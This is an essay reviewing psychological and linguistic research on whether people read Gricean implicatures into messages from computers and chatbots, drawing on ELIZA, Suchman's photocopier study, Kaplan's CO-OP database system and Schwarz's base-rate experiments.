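# Do People Draw Implicatures from Computers, Robots and Chatbots?

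## What an implicature is, and how to test whether a machine can prompt one

An implicature is something a speaker conveys without stating it. The philosopher Paul Grice used the idea to explain how listeners regularly take more from a sentence than its words mean. His explanation depends on listeners assuming that the speaker is trying to contribute something useful to the conversation. People now read and hear a great deal of language from computers, robots and chatbots. If they make the same assumption about these machines, they will read unstated meaning into the output, and some of it may be false.

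Connolly's *Conversations with Chatbots* gives the example of someone leaving a long, boring film. A friend asks what he thought of it, and he replies that he was delighted when the credits started rolling. Taken literally, this reports his mood at one moment and gives no verdict on the film. The friend assumes that he is answering her question rather than changing the subject, so she looks for a belief of his that would make the reply an answer. People are glad to see the credits when they wanted the film to stop, and they usually want a film to stop because they dislike it. The reply makes sense if he disliked this one. He can see that she can reason this way, and he says nothing to prevent it, so she concludes that he meant he did not enjoy the film.

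Grice's name for the assumption behind her reasoning is the cooperative principle: participants contribute what the accepted purpose of the conversation requires at that point. In Connolly's abbreviated version of the theory, a speaker who utters one thing implicates another when

- the listener presumes that the speaker is following the cooperative principle,
- the listener can keep up that presumption only by supposing that the speaker believes the unstated thing, and
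- the speaker believes or knows that the listener can work this out.

The last condition requires a speaker with beliefs. Connolly argues that nothing in the design of a chatbot built on a large language model (a program trained to predict how a text continues) justifies attributing beliefs to it. On a strict reading of Grice, then, a chatbot cannot implicate anything, and a person cannot implicate anything to a chatbot, since it presumes nothing about the person. Connolly leaves open whether chatbots do something functionally similar to believing. Researchers can run experiments on users without settling this, because the first two conditions concern the listener. A listener can presume that a machine is cooperating when it isn't, and in that sense can draw an implicature that the machine never made.

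### The maxims and the kinds of unstated meaning

Grice sorted the demands of cooperation into four maxims. The maxim of quantity is to give as much information as the exchange needs. When a traveller asks a rail company's chatbot which morning trains carry bicycles and it lists the 7:10 and the 8:40, she concludes that the 7:50 does not. The maxim of quality is to avoid saying what you believe is false or have no grounds for, so a driver whose navigation system announces a closed bridge assumes the system has data about that bridge. The maxim of relation is to be relevant. Someone who asks a smart speaker whether to water the garden and hears that rain will start at nine decides not to water it. The maxim of manner is to be clear and orderly, so a user who sees "Restart the router and open the app" on a help screen will do the two things in that order.

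The traveller's inference is one of many that depend on what a speaker could have said but did not. In *Flexible Expectations of Speaker Informativeness Shape Pragmatic Inference*, Fairchild and Papafragou illustrate the best-studied kind with the sentence "Some of my dogs bark". The sentence is literally true even if all the dogs bark, but listeners tend to infer that not all of them do, because an owner who knew that they all barked would have said "all". Linguists call this inference from a weaker word to the denial of a stronger one a scalar implicature. The speaker can cancel it without contradiction ("some of them bark, in fact all of them do").

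Presupposition works differently from implicature. Someone who asks "Did you see the gun?" takes for granted that there was a gun, whether the answer is yes or no. That assumption comes mostly from the definite article, so the listener need not ask why the speaker chose those words over others.

Both what a message says and what it implies can be false. A false implicature is a false inference that a message invites, whether or not it was intended. Suppose a customer asks a shop's chatbot whether a jacket is waterproof, and it displays "The hood is waterproof". If the whole jacket is waterproof, the reply is true, but the customer wrongly infers that the rest of the jacket isn't.

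### The same words from different speakers

How much a listener infers varies with who is talking, even when both are human. Wu and Cai (2026) review the evidence in *Speaker effects in language comprehension* and attribute much of this variation to a "speaker model". A more general term is "partner model", which means the listener's beliefs about what a particular speaker knows, intends and can do with language.

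Some of the evidence comes from eye movements. When people hear an instruction to pick up "the tall glass" from a table with a tall glass, a short glass and a tall pitcher, their eyes start moving to the glass on the word "tall". The pitcher is tall too, but a speaker with only one pitcher in view has no reason to mention its height. Grodner and Sedivy (2011), in *The Effect Of Speaker-Specific Information On Pragmatic Inferences*, tested whether people still make these early glances when the speaker doesn't follow such conventions. One group heard an ordinary speaker. The experimenters told the other group that the speaker had an impairment affecting his language and social skills, and he added needless adjectives in 88% of cases where a bare noun would have done. The early glances disappeared in the second group.

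Either the warning or the speech itself could have caused this. Gardner, Dix and colleagues (2021), in *Online pragmatic interpretations of scalar adjectives are affected by perceived speaker reliability*, repeated the comparison with recorded speech and 48 students, and again found the early glances only with the reliable speaker. They then played the odd descriptions to 24 more students without mentioning any impairment. The glances were missing there too, and an unplanned analysis suggested that nine or ten redundant descriptions at the start had been enough to suppress them. An absent effect in 24 people is weak evidence on its own, but the contrast between the reliable speaker and the two unreliable conditions was clear across all 72 participants. Neither study tested a warning followed by normal speech, the combination that most resembles telling people that a well-formed text came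 from a computer.

There is evidence that people can judge the same written sentence differently depending on who they are told produced it. In 2018 Fairchild and Papafragou, in *Sins of omission are more likely to be forgiven in non-native speakers*, gave readers under-informative statements such as "Some people have noses with two nostrils". Wu and Cai report that readers judged these more plausible when they believed that a non-native speaker had produced them. Four later experiments, in *Pragmatics and social meaning*, suggest that this is because people are more likely to attribute a non-native speaker's omission to inability, and less likely to attribute it to unwillingness to say more. However, a higher plausibility rating is ambiguous, because the reader may never have derived the absurd implicature "not everyone", or may have derived it and excused the speaker.

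The speaker's knowledge matters as well as their skill. In *Speaker Knowledge Influences The Comprehension Of Pragmatic Inferences* (Bergen and Grodner, 2012), people read "some" in contexts where the speaker should know whether "all" was true and in contexts where the speaker only might know. This difference immediately affected the inference readers drew.

Bohn and Frank (2025), in *Pragmatics as Social Inference About Intentional Action*, moved from knowledge to intention with a simple game. A cartoon animal stands between two tables. One table holds a single unfamiliar object, and the other holds an object of the same kind plus a different one. The animal turns to the fuller table and asks for a toy by an invented name such as "dax", and participants click on the object they think it wants. An animal that wanted the duplicated object could have turned to the table where it lay alone,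 so the sensible guess is the other object. In the first experiment, 57 people made that guess in about 80% of trials (chance was 50%), and whether the animal spoke, pointed or only looked made no reliable difference. In another experiment, with 40 people, the rate was 67% when the animal could see both tables and 51% when a barrier hid the single-object table from it.

Bohn and Frank then changed why the animal turned, with 30 participants in each version. When a second animal appeared and said "hi", people made the inference in 64% of trials, against 75% when the turn was deliberate, but the difference was not reliable. When a bell rang instead, the figures were 59% and 74%, which they treat as tentative support. In the last version, a tornado picked the animal up, whirled it around and dropped it facing the fuller table. People made the inference in 53% of these trials, against 80% for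 a deliberate turn, and the difference was reliable.

I think the tornado can't stand in for a machine without intentions, or at least not without an extra step. The animal still asked for its toy on purpose, and only the direction it faced was an accident. The tornado also removed any connection between the animal's wishes and the table it faced, whereas a chatbot's reply depends on the question, whether or not the chatbot has intentions.

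### Three predictions for machines

One prediction is that people apply their expectations of humans to machines without reflection. It comes from the "computers are social actors" (CASA) view, which Clifford Nass, Byron Reeves and colleagues developed in the 1990s. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) reports that people in the group's experiments returned a computer's politeness, applied gender stereotypes to it and favoured it when it was on their team, even while denying that computers warranted such treatment. Reeves and Nass argued that because only living things behaved socially for nearly all of human history, the brain has not evolved a separate automatic response to machines that give off the same cues. On their account, neither experience nor a few decades should weaken the effect.

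Heyselaar (2023), in *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers*, tested that by repeating a 1994 experiment. A computer showed each student 20 facts about American culture, ran a 12-question test and displayed praise for its own teaching. The student then rated the session, either on the same computer or on an identical one in another room. People tend to rate someone's performance more kindly when that person asks for the rating, and the original students did the same for the computer. Their ratings averaged 5.6 on the same machine and 4.5 on the other, with ten students in each condition. Heyselaar's 132 participants gave an average of 5.7 in both conditions.

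The theory can still be defended. Heyselaar notes that people now assume computers share data, so participants may have answered politely on both machines. The participants were also young, with an average age under 23, and a later preprint, *Generational differences in the strength of the CASA effect*, found no effect among adults aged 18 to 29 but found one among older adults, particularly those between 43 and 51. Heyselaar suspects that the effect belongs to new technology and fades with familiarity. Petrasch and Jucks (2026), in *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs*, accept this and expect the effect to occur with chatbots, which are still new and give richer social cues than a desktop computer. In any case, the 1994 experiment measured whether people were polite to a computer, which they could be without working out any unstated meaning.

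A different prediction is that people treat the machine as a less competent speaker, much as listeners treated the speaker who overused adjectives. They would still draw implicatures, but less often or less firmly, depending on how competent they thought the machine was. They might even infer more from a machine than from a person. For example, a user who thinks a timetable program lists every train may read more into a missing train than into a station clerk's failure to mention it.

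People may instead not draw the inference at all, because they see no intention behind the words. If so, better grammar or wider knowledge would not help the machine, because listeners would still not think it had chosen its words in order to communicate.

A formula that Wu and Cai use for human speakers makes the differences easier to see:

$$p(\text{meaning} \mid \text{form}, \text{speaker}) \propto p(\text{form} \mid \text{meaning}, \text{speaker}) \times p(\text{meaning} \mid \text{speaker})$$

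The probability of a meaning, given the words and the speaker, depends on how likely the speaker is to use those words for that meaning and how likely the meaning was beforehand. As an example with invented numbers, suppose a backup program displays "The backup contains some of your files" to a user who had thought a complete and a partial backup equally likely. If the user expects the word "some" for 90% of partial backups and 10% of complete ones, as with a careful human speaker, the probability that files are missing rises to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1), or 90%. If the user thinks the program is sloppy and expects "some" for 50% of complete backups instead of 10%, the probability is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or about 64%. If the user thinks the wording is unrelated to the state of the backup, the probability stays at 50%.

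The last case is a problem for the prediction about intention. A program without intentions can still follow a rule to print "all" whenever the backup is complete. A user who knows the rule can infer from "some" that files are missing, much as one reads a fuel gauge, without treating the program as a cooperative partner. The user may also be thinking of the people who wrote the message. So an inference from a machine's words does not by itself show that anyone applied the cooperative principle to the machine.

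### What a source label adds

In a source-label design, researchers give all participants the same words but tell some that the words came from a human and others that they came from a machine. Any difference between the groups beyond chance must come from what participants believe about the source.

Suppose that 70% of the people who read the backup message from a program conclude that files are missing. That figure fits a discount if 90% would have concluded the same from a human technician, and automatic transfer if 70% would have. It may also reflect no implicature, if 70% of users would expect missing files after any message about a backup, so a good experiment also needs a neutral message for comparison. A study that tests only a machine cannot distinguish a discount from automatic transfer. The same limit applies to a study by Petrasch and Jucks in which the machine was the listener.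 Their 327 students expected ChatGPT's voice function to detect a user's sarcasm when the students themselves had the background information that revealed it. All the scenarios involved a chatbot, so the result cannot show whether the students expected more or less of it than they would of a person.

Differences between the labels are hard to interpret, though, because calling the source a program changes what readers believe about its knowledge, accuracy and purposes all at once, and some participants may not believe the label. Equal results are even harder to interpret. Heyselaar calculated that detecting a medium-sized difference with 80% probability takes 64 people per group, so a small study that finds no difference is weak evidence that none exists. Even in a large study, people could reach the same answer for different reasons, trusting the technician to cooperate and the program to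 follow its rule. Because the wording stays fixed, the design also misses any effects of how machines actually phrase things.

For some purposes, it is enough to study only messages from machines. If a computer's message makes users wrongly believe that their files are missing, the harm is the same whether or not the same message from a technician would have misled them.

Drawing an inference, believing it and acting on it are separate. Suppose a woman asks a chatbot whether a pharmacy opens on Sundays and it replies, "It opens on Saturdays". She may infer that the reply suggests the pharmacy is closed on Sunday. Whether she believes that depends on how far she trusts the chatbot's information. She may stay at home without believing it because the trip is long, or go anyway because she needs the medicine. Asking her what the reply meant measures the inference, asking when the pharmacy opens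 measures her belief, and watching where she goes measures her action. These measures can give different results, even in the laboratory. In the first experiment by Gardner and colleagues, the speaker's reliability changed where listeners looked while the sentence was still unfolding, but had almost no effect on what they chose. They clicked on the correct object in all but one of 768 critical trials.

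## Early users who took a program's replies to be relevant

Users saw purpose in computer output decades before language models existed. The best-known early case is ELIZA, a program that the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum wrote at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to hold typed conversations in English. As Weizenbaum explains in *ELIZA* (1966), the program searched each sentence for keywords. A keyword triggered a rule that split the sentence into parts, and another rule combined some of those parts with stock wording to make a reply. For example, a rule for "I am" could turn "I am very unhappy these days" into "How long have you been very unhappy these days?" without any representation of unhappiness.

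ELIZA's most famous role was a psychotherapist, which Weizenbaum chose because a therapist can appear to know nothing about the world without seeming incompetent. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist replies, "Tell me about boats," the patient will assume that she has a reason for asking, not that she has never heard of boats. Weizenbaum stressed that this assumption comes from the patient, and he thought that ELIZA's users made it too. In Grice's terms, they kept up the presumption of cooperation by crediting the program with an aim.

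Weizenbaum offered this as an explanation but did not test it. He also reported that some people were hard to convince that ELIZA wasn't human. Their trust in its replies is poor evidence of how people interpret machines, because they thought they were reading a person's words.

### Advice from random answers

Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, found support for Weizenbaum's explanation in an experiment by the sociologist Harold Garfinkel. Her thesis, *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985; published as a book in 1987), describes how students talked about their personal problems to someone they believed was a student counsellor, who sat in another room and could answer only yes or no. There were ten students, according to Quality Research International's *Social Research Glossary*. The answers were random, but the students took each one as advice on the question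 they had just asked. One asked whether he should come to school every night after supper to study, and the answer was no. He later reported that the counsellor had said he shouldn't come to school and study.

When the counsellor's answers contradicted each other, the students supposed that he had learned more in the meantime and changed his mind, or that he had some deeper purpose. Sometimes they reinterpreted his earlier answers, or reread their own question so that the latest answer fit it. They generally thought the advice had helped.

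Suchman argues that if people can find a course of advice in random answers, the apparent intelligence of a conversation with ELIZA may also come from how the user interprets the replies. Garfinkel's experiment makes that plausible, but his students thought they were talking to a human counsellor with a professional reason to help them. The experiment shows how far people will go to make sense of such a person's answers, but leaves open whether they would go as far for a program. Because ELIZA's replies reused the user's own words, they may also have needed less charitable interpretation than the counsellor's.

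### The photocopier that displayed instructions

Suchman's own evidence came from a photocopier. According to Duguid's *On rereading* (2013), a copier with many functions had little advantage over its rivals if customers could use only the three or four that every copier had. More detailed instructions tended to overwhelm people, so Xerox tried an "expert help system", a computer that would display instructions on the copier and respond to what the user did.

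Suchman had already spent about 20 hours in offices watching new users work the same copier from written instructions instead of the help system. They were visibly confused, and she was confused too when she tried to work out why, so she decided she needed video. To study the help system, she gave first-time users tasks that had caused trouble in real offices and left them alone with the machine. She encouraged them to work in pairs, because two people sharing a simple job tell each other what they think is going on. She divided each transcript into four columns. Two held the users' words and actions, one for those the copier's sensors could detect and one for those they could not. The other two held what the machine displayed or did and the designer's reason for it.

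The help system first asked about the job. The program used the answers to select a series of steps, each with requirements that the sensors could check, such as a closed cover. It worked backwards from the last step to find the first unfinished one and displayed the instructions for it. The program checked again when an action changed the state of the copier. One display could contain several instructions, but often only the last called for an action that the sensors could detect.

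In one recording, two people wanted four copies of a document with several loose pages. Earlier copiers had required users to put each page on the glass separately. This one had a tray that took the whole stack, and the display told them to load all the pages. They don't seem to have read that instruction, and loaded only the first page. A sensor detected paper in the tray, which met the program's requirement, so the display then told them to press Start. They did, and got four copies of page one.

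"So it made four of the first?" one of them asked, and looked at the display, which showed a message that the copies had been made. She said "Okay". The message was true, and it fitted both her understanding of the job and the designer's. She thought the machine had finished the first page of a longer document, but the program had reached the end of a job.

She took page one out of the tray and held page two over it, asking whether the display "says to put it in yet", as if she were unsure only about the timing. Then she put it in. The program had just moved on to the instruction to collect the copies, but paper was in the tray again, so it went back to the instruction to remove the original. She read this aloud and took it to match what she had already done, which was to move the original and put in the second page. The job then stalled because the program could not continue until someone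 emptied the tray, and the users thought they had done their part.

Nothing on the display was false, but each new instruction seemed to confirm the last action. Suchman thinks users generally expect a new instruction to mean this. She thinks they also take an unchanged display to mean that they have left something unfinished, and a returning instruction to mean that they should repeat the action or correct something in it. These expectations make sense with a human instructor. In a study by Burke that Suchman discusses, people who taught an apprentice to assemble a toy pump face to face gave a short description first and then watched to see whether it was enough. When an instructor like that moves on, the apprentice has good reason to think the step went well, whereas the copier's program moved on because there was paper in the tray.

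Several pairs made a different mistake while copying a bound document. For this, the copier had a large hinged attachment with a sliding cover inside it. When the instruction to slide the document cover to the left appeared on the display, they shut the whole attachment. It had to be open for the job, so the program went back to the instruction for opening it. Although they had followed that instruction shortly before, one pair took it for the next step and concluded that they must have closed the cover correctly. One of them pointed out that she hadn't slid anything to the left and had "just banged it down", but they carried on.

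Another pair reread the instruction and decided that they had already done everything in it. One of them concluded that the machine was "supposed to do it by itself", and they waited. When nothing happened, they looked for a mistake in what they had done. The explanation on the display was that opening the attachment allowed the user to place the document on the glass, and one of them inferred that their document wasn't lying on the glass properly. The copier could not detect how the document was lying, and the designers had written the explanation for every user, but she read it as a comment on her own mistake. Both pairs eventually found the right cover, the first pair after going through the repeated instructions again.

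The recordings are good evidence of what these users inferred, because the users explained their reasoning to each other at the time, without a researcher asking leading questions, and then acted on it. But the recordings can't show how common such inferences are, because Suchman picked tasks that she knew caused trouble and did not count how often each kind of inference occurred. She considered a controlled experiment premature, since she would have had to decide in advance which circumstances mattered.

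These inferences are weaker evidence that users treated the copier as a conversational partner. The display usually did change because someone had completed a step, so a user could learn to read it like a fuel gauge. The inference about the document's position is harder to account for this way, because it depends on why the display would show that explanation at that moment. Even so, someone who is stuck may also search a sentence in a printed manual for a hint about what she has missed. Suchman attributes the inferences to expectations that people bring from human conversation, but she had no comparison group who received the same instructions from a human expert. The closest comparison is a recording in which one user read the display aloud while her partner struggled with a latch. The user who was reading waited, asked "Got that?" and offered to read the instruction again. This shows some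 of what a person can add to written instructions, but not whether people infer more from the same words when a person has chosen them.

### True answers from a database

The copier users were already mistaken about the job when they looked at the display, and a true message didn't correct them. Jerrold Kaplan, a computer scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, studied the same problem in programs that answered English questions from a database. In his 1978 paper *Indirect Responses to Loaded Questions*, he imagines a user asking which students got an F in a particular course in spring 1977. The program replies "Nil". The user asks whether anyone failed and gets "No", then asks how many people passed and gets "Zero". The user learns that the course didn't run only after asking whether it did. A less persistent user would have stopped after the first reply, believing that the course had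 run and everyone had passed.

Kaplan explains the false belief by noting that people don't normally ask a question if they already know that only one answer is possible. Someone who knew that the course hadn't run would know that nobody could have failed it and would have no reason to ask who did. So asking the question shows that the user believes the course ran. Kaplan calls such a belief a "presumption" of the question, which he defines as something that follows from every direct answer, or from all but one. Here, an answer such as "three students" implies that the course ran, and only "None" doesn't. But a cooperative speaker who noticed the user's mistake would have corrected it, so a bare "None" seems to confirm that there was a course.

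Users can then draw further false conclusions. In *Preventing False Inferences* (1984), Joshi, Webber and Weischedel imagine a user who asks how many French students failed a course and receives the answer "None". The user may conclude that French students do rather well in a difficult subject, when the database may contain no French students.

Kaplan calls such narrow replies "stonewalling", and he built a program, CO-OP, to avoid them. It treated a question as a chain of linked sets. "Which students got Fs in linguistics courses?" links students, Fs, courses and linguistics, and the user presumes that each connected part of the chain matches something in the database. CO-OP first looked up the whole question. If it found nothing, it looked up the smaller parts, nine in this example, and reported the smallest one that also had no matches. When the database had no linguistics courses, the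 reply was "I don't know of any linguistics courses". This reply corrects the user's mistake and answers the question, since nobody can get an F in a course that doesn't exist.

The method required no special knowledge of universities, because CO-OP found the presumptions in the wording of the question. It ran the extra search only when the first one found nothing, so ordinary questions took no longer to answer. Kaplan ran a pilot version on a database that the National Center for Atmospheric Research used to track its computer projects.

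CO-OP's correction could help only when an answer came back empty, but other answers can mislead too. Joshi and colleagues studied cases in which a reply could mislead even if the user's question contained no mistake. Suppose a user asks whether Sam is an associate professor, and he is. If most associate professors have tenure, the user may assume that Sam does too, so the program should add that he doesn't. In another example, a student who is doing badly asks whether he can drop a course. It is too late, but a bare "No" from an expert suggests that nothing else can be done. The better reply adds that he can take an incomplete and ask for more time to finish the work.

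Joshi had proposed a stricter version of Grice's maxim of quality to cover such cases. If a planned statement is true but might lead the hearer to a conclusion that the speaker believes is false, the speaker must add something to prevent it. Without a limit, this rule would require a program to anticipate every conclusion that a user might draw. Joshi and colleagues therefore apply it only to conclusions that the program can check against the information already in focus when it works out its answer. They admit that the program will miss other false inferences and that they still need to define "in focus" more precisely. The tenure example depends on that definition, since they say only that the question of tenure "may be in context".

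The rule would not have been enough for the copier users, because it applies when the program has information that contradicts the user's conclusion, and the help system had no record of how many pages their document was supposed to have. A more specific message might still have exposed the mistake. If the display had shown that the copier had made four copies of a one-page document, the user who asked about "the first" would have had a specific claim to disagree with.

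These proposals rest on arguments about what a reasonable user would infer. Kaplan asserts that when a program accepts ordinary English, users will expect it to follow the conventions of human conversation. That is plausible, but his stonewalling dialogue and the user in his demonstration of CO-OP are both hypothetical. Neither paper measures how many people conclude from a program's "None" that the course ran, or whether more would conclude this if a clerk in the registrar's office gave the same answer.

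Some researchers thought it better to lower users' expectations than to build programs that met them. Suchman quotes Fitter, who argued in 1979 that a computer's language should make its procedures apparent and not lead users to expect unrealistic powers of inference. On this approach, a database asked which students failed a course might print "0 matching records" instead of "None". The user could still conclude that the course ran and nobody failed it, so this wording would help only if people infer less from output that looks mechanical.

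## Messages said to be produced by a computer without any purpose

The social psychologist Norbert Schwarz suspected that some well-known errors of judgment occur because participants trust the experimenter to tell them only what matters. To test this, he and his colleagues made messages look as if a computer had picked the sentences at random, so that participants would have no reason to think the sentences were chosen for their relevance.

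### The engineers and the lawyers

The error they examined comes from a 1973 experiment by Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Participants read that psychologists had interviewed and tested 100 successful professionals and that there was a short sketch of each. Some participants were told that the group contained 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and others were told the reverse. They then read five of the sketches and estimated how likely each person was to be an engineer. One sketch described a man who took no interest in politics and spent his free time on carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles. Participants thought he was probably an engineer, whichever mix they had read about.

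The mix should have affected their answers. By Bayes' theorem,

$$\frac{p(\text{engineer} \mid \text{sketch})}{p(\text{lawyer} \mid \text{sketch})} = \frac{p(\text{sketch} \mid \text{engineer})}{p(\text{sketch} \mid \text{lawyer})} \times \frac{p(\text{engineer})}{p(\text{lawyer})}$$

If the sketch is four times as likely to describe an engineer as a lawyer, the probability that the man is an engineer is about 63% when engineers make up 30% of the group and about 90% when they make up 70%. Psychologists call the engineers' share of the group the base rate, and they call the participants' mistake base-rate neglect.

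*Base-rates, representativeness, and the logic of conversation* (Schwarz, Strack and colleagues, 1987; published in a journal in 1991) points out that the instructions strongly suggested the sketches mattered. Psychologists, whom most people regard as experts on personality, had collected the information. The instructions added that a panel of experts had done the same task very accurately, and promised a bonus for getting close to the panel's answers. The sketch also changed from one question to the next while the base rate stayed the same, so anyone who ignored the sketches would have given the same answer five times, and a cooperative speaker would hardly set such a task. In Grice's terms, participants relied on the maxim of relation, which the experimenters had broken by supplying a sketch of little value.

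### A sketch from a computer

In their own experiment, Schwarz and colleagues gave 44 German students a sketch of "Hans K.", closely modelled on the man with the puzzles, and told them that 30 of the 100 people in the group were engineers. Half the students read that a person had written the sketch, and the other half that a computer had picked the sentences at random from a file on Hans K.

The experiment also varied what kind of problem the students thought they were solving. In the psychology version, psychologists had collected the information and psychologists were good at the task. In the statistics version, unspecified "researchers" had collected it and statisticians were good at the task. Each of the four conditions had 11 students, and their mean estimates of the probability that Hans K. was an engineer were as follows.

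| | Sketch written by a person | Sentences drawn by a computer |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology problem | 76% | 40% |
| Statistics problem | 55% | 74% |

For the psychology problem, attributing the sketch to a computer made a large and reliable difference. Someone who moves from 30% to 76% treats the sketch as about seven times as likely to describe an engineer as a lawyer, while someone who moves from 30% to 40% treats it as only about one and a half times as likely. Schwarz and colleagues conclude that students gave the sketch less weight when it lacked the "guarantee of relevance" that usually comes with human communication.

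Schwarz (1993), in *Judgement in a social context*, reports only this half of the experiment. In the statistics problem, the estimate was higher with the computer, rising from 55% to 74%. This rise was not reliable by itself (p = 0.10), but the computer's effect clearly differed between the two problems (p < 0.002). If the computer had simply removed the assumption of relevance, the estimate should have been low for both problems.

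Schwarz and colleagues had considered this outcome in advance but had not firmly predicted it. Statisticians value random samples because they tend to represent the whole they are drawn from. Students who were thinking about statistics may therefore have trusted a random selection from the file more than a summary by a researcher who might know little about personality. If so, they were considering how the sentences had been chosen and what that method was good for, so the same label, "drawn at random by a computer", could either lower or raise their trust in the sketch.

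The result also calls for caution because each condition had only eleven students. A mean of 40% could come from students who used the sketch a little, or from students who ignored it, some answering 30% and others 50%. The two versions differed in layout as well as stated source. The person's sketch was a typed paragraph, while the computer's was a printout with each sentence on its own line and an arbitrary number in front of it. A numbered list may give a weaker impression of a man than a paragraph does.

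The students also got the printout from a human experimenter, so they could have thought that the experimenter had a reason for showing it to them, even if the computer had no reason for picking those sentences. A further experiment by Schwarz and colleagues, with 48 American students and no computer, shows how much people can infer from an experimenter's choices. Students who judged a single sketch against a 30% base rate gave a mean estimate of 62%. The mean was 73% among students who had first judged a different person from the same group, and 51% among those who had first judged the same person against a 10% base rate. The students seem to have given more weight to whatever the experimenter varied.

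### Metaphors from poets and from a program

Gibbs, Kushner and Mills (1991) attributed short comparisons either to famous twentieth-century poets or to a computer program that randomly combined words from a list. Some comparisons were metaphorical ("A family album is like a museum"), some literal ("An art gallery is like a museum") and some meant to make no sense ("A tortoise shell is like an art gallery"). Readers have to work out what the writer of a metaphor had in mind, and they can attempt this more easily if they think a person wrote it.

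Participants rated both metaphors and literal comparisons as more meaningful when they thought poets had written them. In another experiment, participants decided as quickly as they could whether each comparison was meaningful. When they thought poets had written the comparisons, they accepted metaphors faster but took longer to reject nonsensical comparisons. Other participants wrote out what the comparisons meant, and they came up with more interpretations when they thought the comparisons came from poets rather than the program.

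Participants took longer to reject nonsense attributed to poets, which suggests that they searched harder for a meaning, as Garfinkel's students did with the counsellor's random answers. If the poets had only put participants in a more generous mood, they might have accepted more of the nonsense without spending extra time on it. But decision time includes everything from reading the words to pressing a button, so it can't show whether participants considered the author while reading or only when deciding.

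Implicature alone can't easily explain the ratings for literal comparisons. Readers can see how an art gallery resembles a museum without guessing at a writer's intentions, yet they found even this comparison less meaningful when it was attributed to the program. The label may have lowered their opinion of everything attributed to the program. They may also have taken "meaningful" to ask whether somebody meant something by the words, in which case the lower rating was a sensible answer and is weak evidence about comprehension.

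The choice of poets makes the contrast especially wide, because famous poets are people who are unusually good with metaphors and choose their words on purpose, while the program was a machine with no skill or purpose. A difference in results could come from any of these contrasts.

### Random selection without a computer

Schwarz reviews two experiments that suggest randomness can have much the same effect without a machine. Across seven studies, Krosnick, Li and Lehman (1990) found that people given a base rate and information about an individual case used the base rate more when it came last. Krosnick and his colleagues explain this as an inference people make in conversation. If a speaker has already given a base rate that would settle the question and then describes an individual, the listener assumes that the description must be important.

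To see whether people read order this way, they asked participants to fill the gaps in a conversation about buying a car. The speaker mentioned that his brother-in-law had endless trouble with a Saab and that a magazine survey had found Saabs more reliable than Volvos. Most participants completed the text so that whichever fact came second seemed to matter more, and most of these had the speaker buy the car that the second fact favoured. In another study, the experimenters told some participants that the order of the information was random, and for them the advantage of coming last largely disappeared.

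People who read an essay tend to think that its author agrees with it, even when they know that someone else assigned the position. Wright and Wells (1988) suspected that readers were looking for a reason why the experimenter had given them the essay. They told some participants that the materials and questions came at random from a larger pool, so some of the material might have no bearing on the questions. These participants drew weaker conclusions about the author's attitude from assigned essays but not from freely written ones, so the warning had not simply made them more cautious about everything.

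As Schwarz describes them, neither experiment attributed the material to a machine. People read less into an order or a selection once they learned that nobody had chosen it. The warning in the essay experiment mentioned randomness, but it also said that some material might be irrelevant. Even so, these inferences weakened without a computer, and the drop from 76% to 40% for Hans K. might also have happened if a psychologist had drawn the sentences at random.

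### A computer that calculated an average

One experiment on what people infer from the precision of a number used a program with a clear job rather than a random one. Zhang and Schwarz (2012) had already found, in *How and Why 1 Year Differs from 365 Days*, that people treat a finer unit as a sign of a better estimate. When a dealership estimated that a car repair would take "1 month", participants gave a range of 24.8 days between the shortest and longest time it might take, compared with 20.6 days when the estimate was "30 days". The effect disappeared when the speaker lacked the relevant knowledge or seemed untrustworthy, so people do not always draw the inference from a human source either.

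A year later, Zhang and Schwarz (2013) reported an experiment with a program in *The power of precise numbers*. They asked 112 people online to estimate what retailers pay for a DVD drive that sold for either $30 or $29.75. Half read that this was the price at a major retailer. The others picked three online stores from a list of five and waited a few seconds while a program supposedly fetched the prices. The program then displayed the average.

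With the retailer's price, participants estimated the cost at $8.20 below the round price but only $4.70 below the precise one. With the program's average, the gaps were $7.60 for the round figure and $8.10 for the precise one, which did not reliably differ. Zhang and Schwarz conclude that precision matters when a human communicator chose it but not when a program calculated it.

This design separates machine origin from randomness, since the program used the stores that the participant had chosen. But it introduces a different problem, because nobody sets an average the way a store sets a price. If three stores charge $28.50, $29.99 and $30.76, the average is $29.75, and the 75 cents is just a result of the arithmetic. A person with a calculator would get the same figure, and a customer could infer just as little from its precision about any store's costs.

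The retailer's price may also have influenced people through something other than communication. A shopper might think that a store charging $29.75 has added a small margin to its costs, while a store charging $30 has rounded up to a convenient figure. This inference is about how shops set prices and would be just as reasonable if the price appeared on an automated display. A better test would have a person calculate the average for some participants and a program report a single store's price for others. The result also needs repeating, because each condition had about 28 people and the difference between the two sources was only just reliable (p < 0.04).

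Zhang and Schwarz's other experiments show that people can use a number while ignoring its precision. They told students that the basketball player LeBron James, fifth in a ranking of shooting percentages, had made 50% or 50.2% of his shots. The more precise figure raised estimates for the player ranked eighth from 41.0% to 47.3%, but it made no reliable difference for the player ranked 108th. Yet later students given either figure guessed 32.5% to 34% for that player, compared with 42% among students given no figure for James.

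### A reply to the user's own question

A reader who knows that the sentences about Hans K. were selected at random has no reason to think that the mathematical puzzles were included because they matter. The reader can then reasonably give the sketch less weight, whether a person or a machine made the selection.

A chatbot's reply usually depends on what the user asked. Suppose a recruiter gives a chatbot a long file on Hans K. and asks whether he sounds more like an engineer or a lawyer, and the reply mentions only the puzzles. She could infer that the puzzles are the most telling thing in the file. She can infer this without thinking that the chatbot wants to help her, because such systems usually pick out what is relevant to a question. Chatbots commonly choose their words partly at random, but from words that the model rates as likely in that conversation, so the reply still depends on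 her question.

The experiments with random text therefore give little reason to expect that she will discount what the chatbot chose to include, though she might still infer less than she would from a colleague who had read the same file. To find out, researchers would have to vary the machine and the purpose separately. A psychologist could either select sentences that bear on the question or pick them at random, and a program could do the same, with identical sentences shown each time. If only purpose matters, both random selections should lower the estimates by about the same amount. If people also discount text because a machine produced it, they should give less weight to the program's deliberate selection than to the psychologist's.

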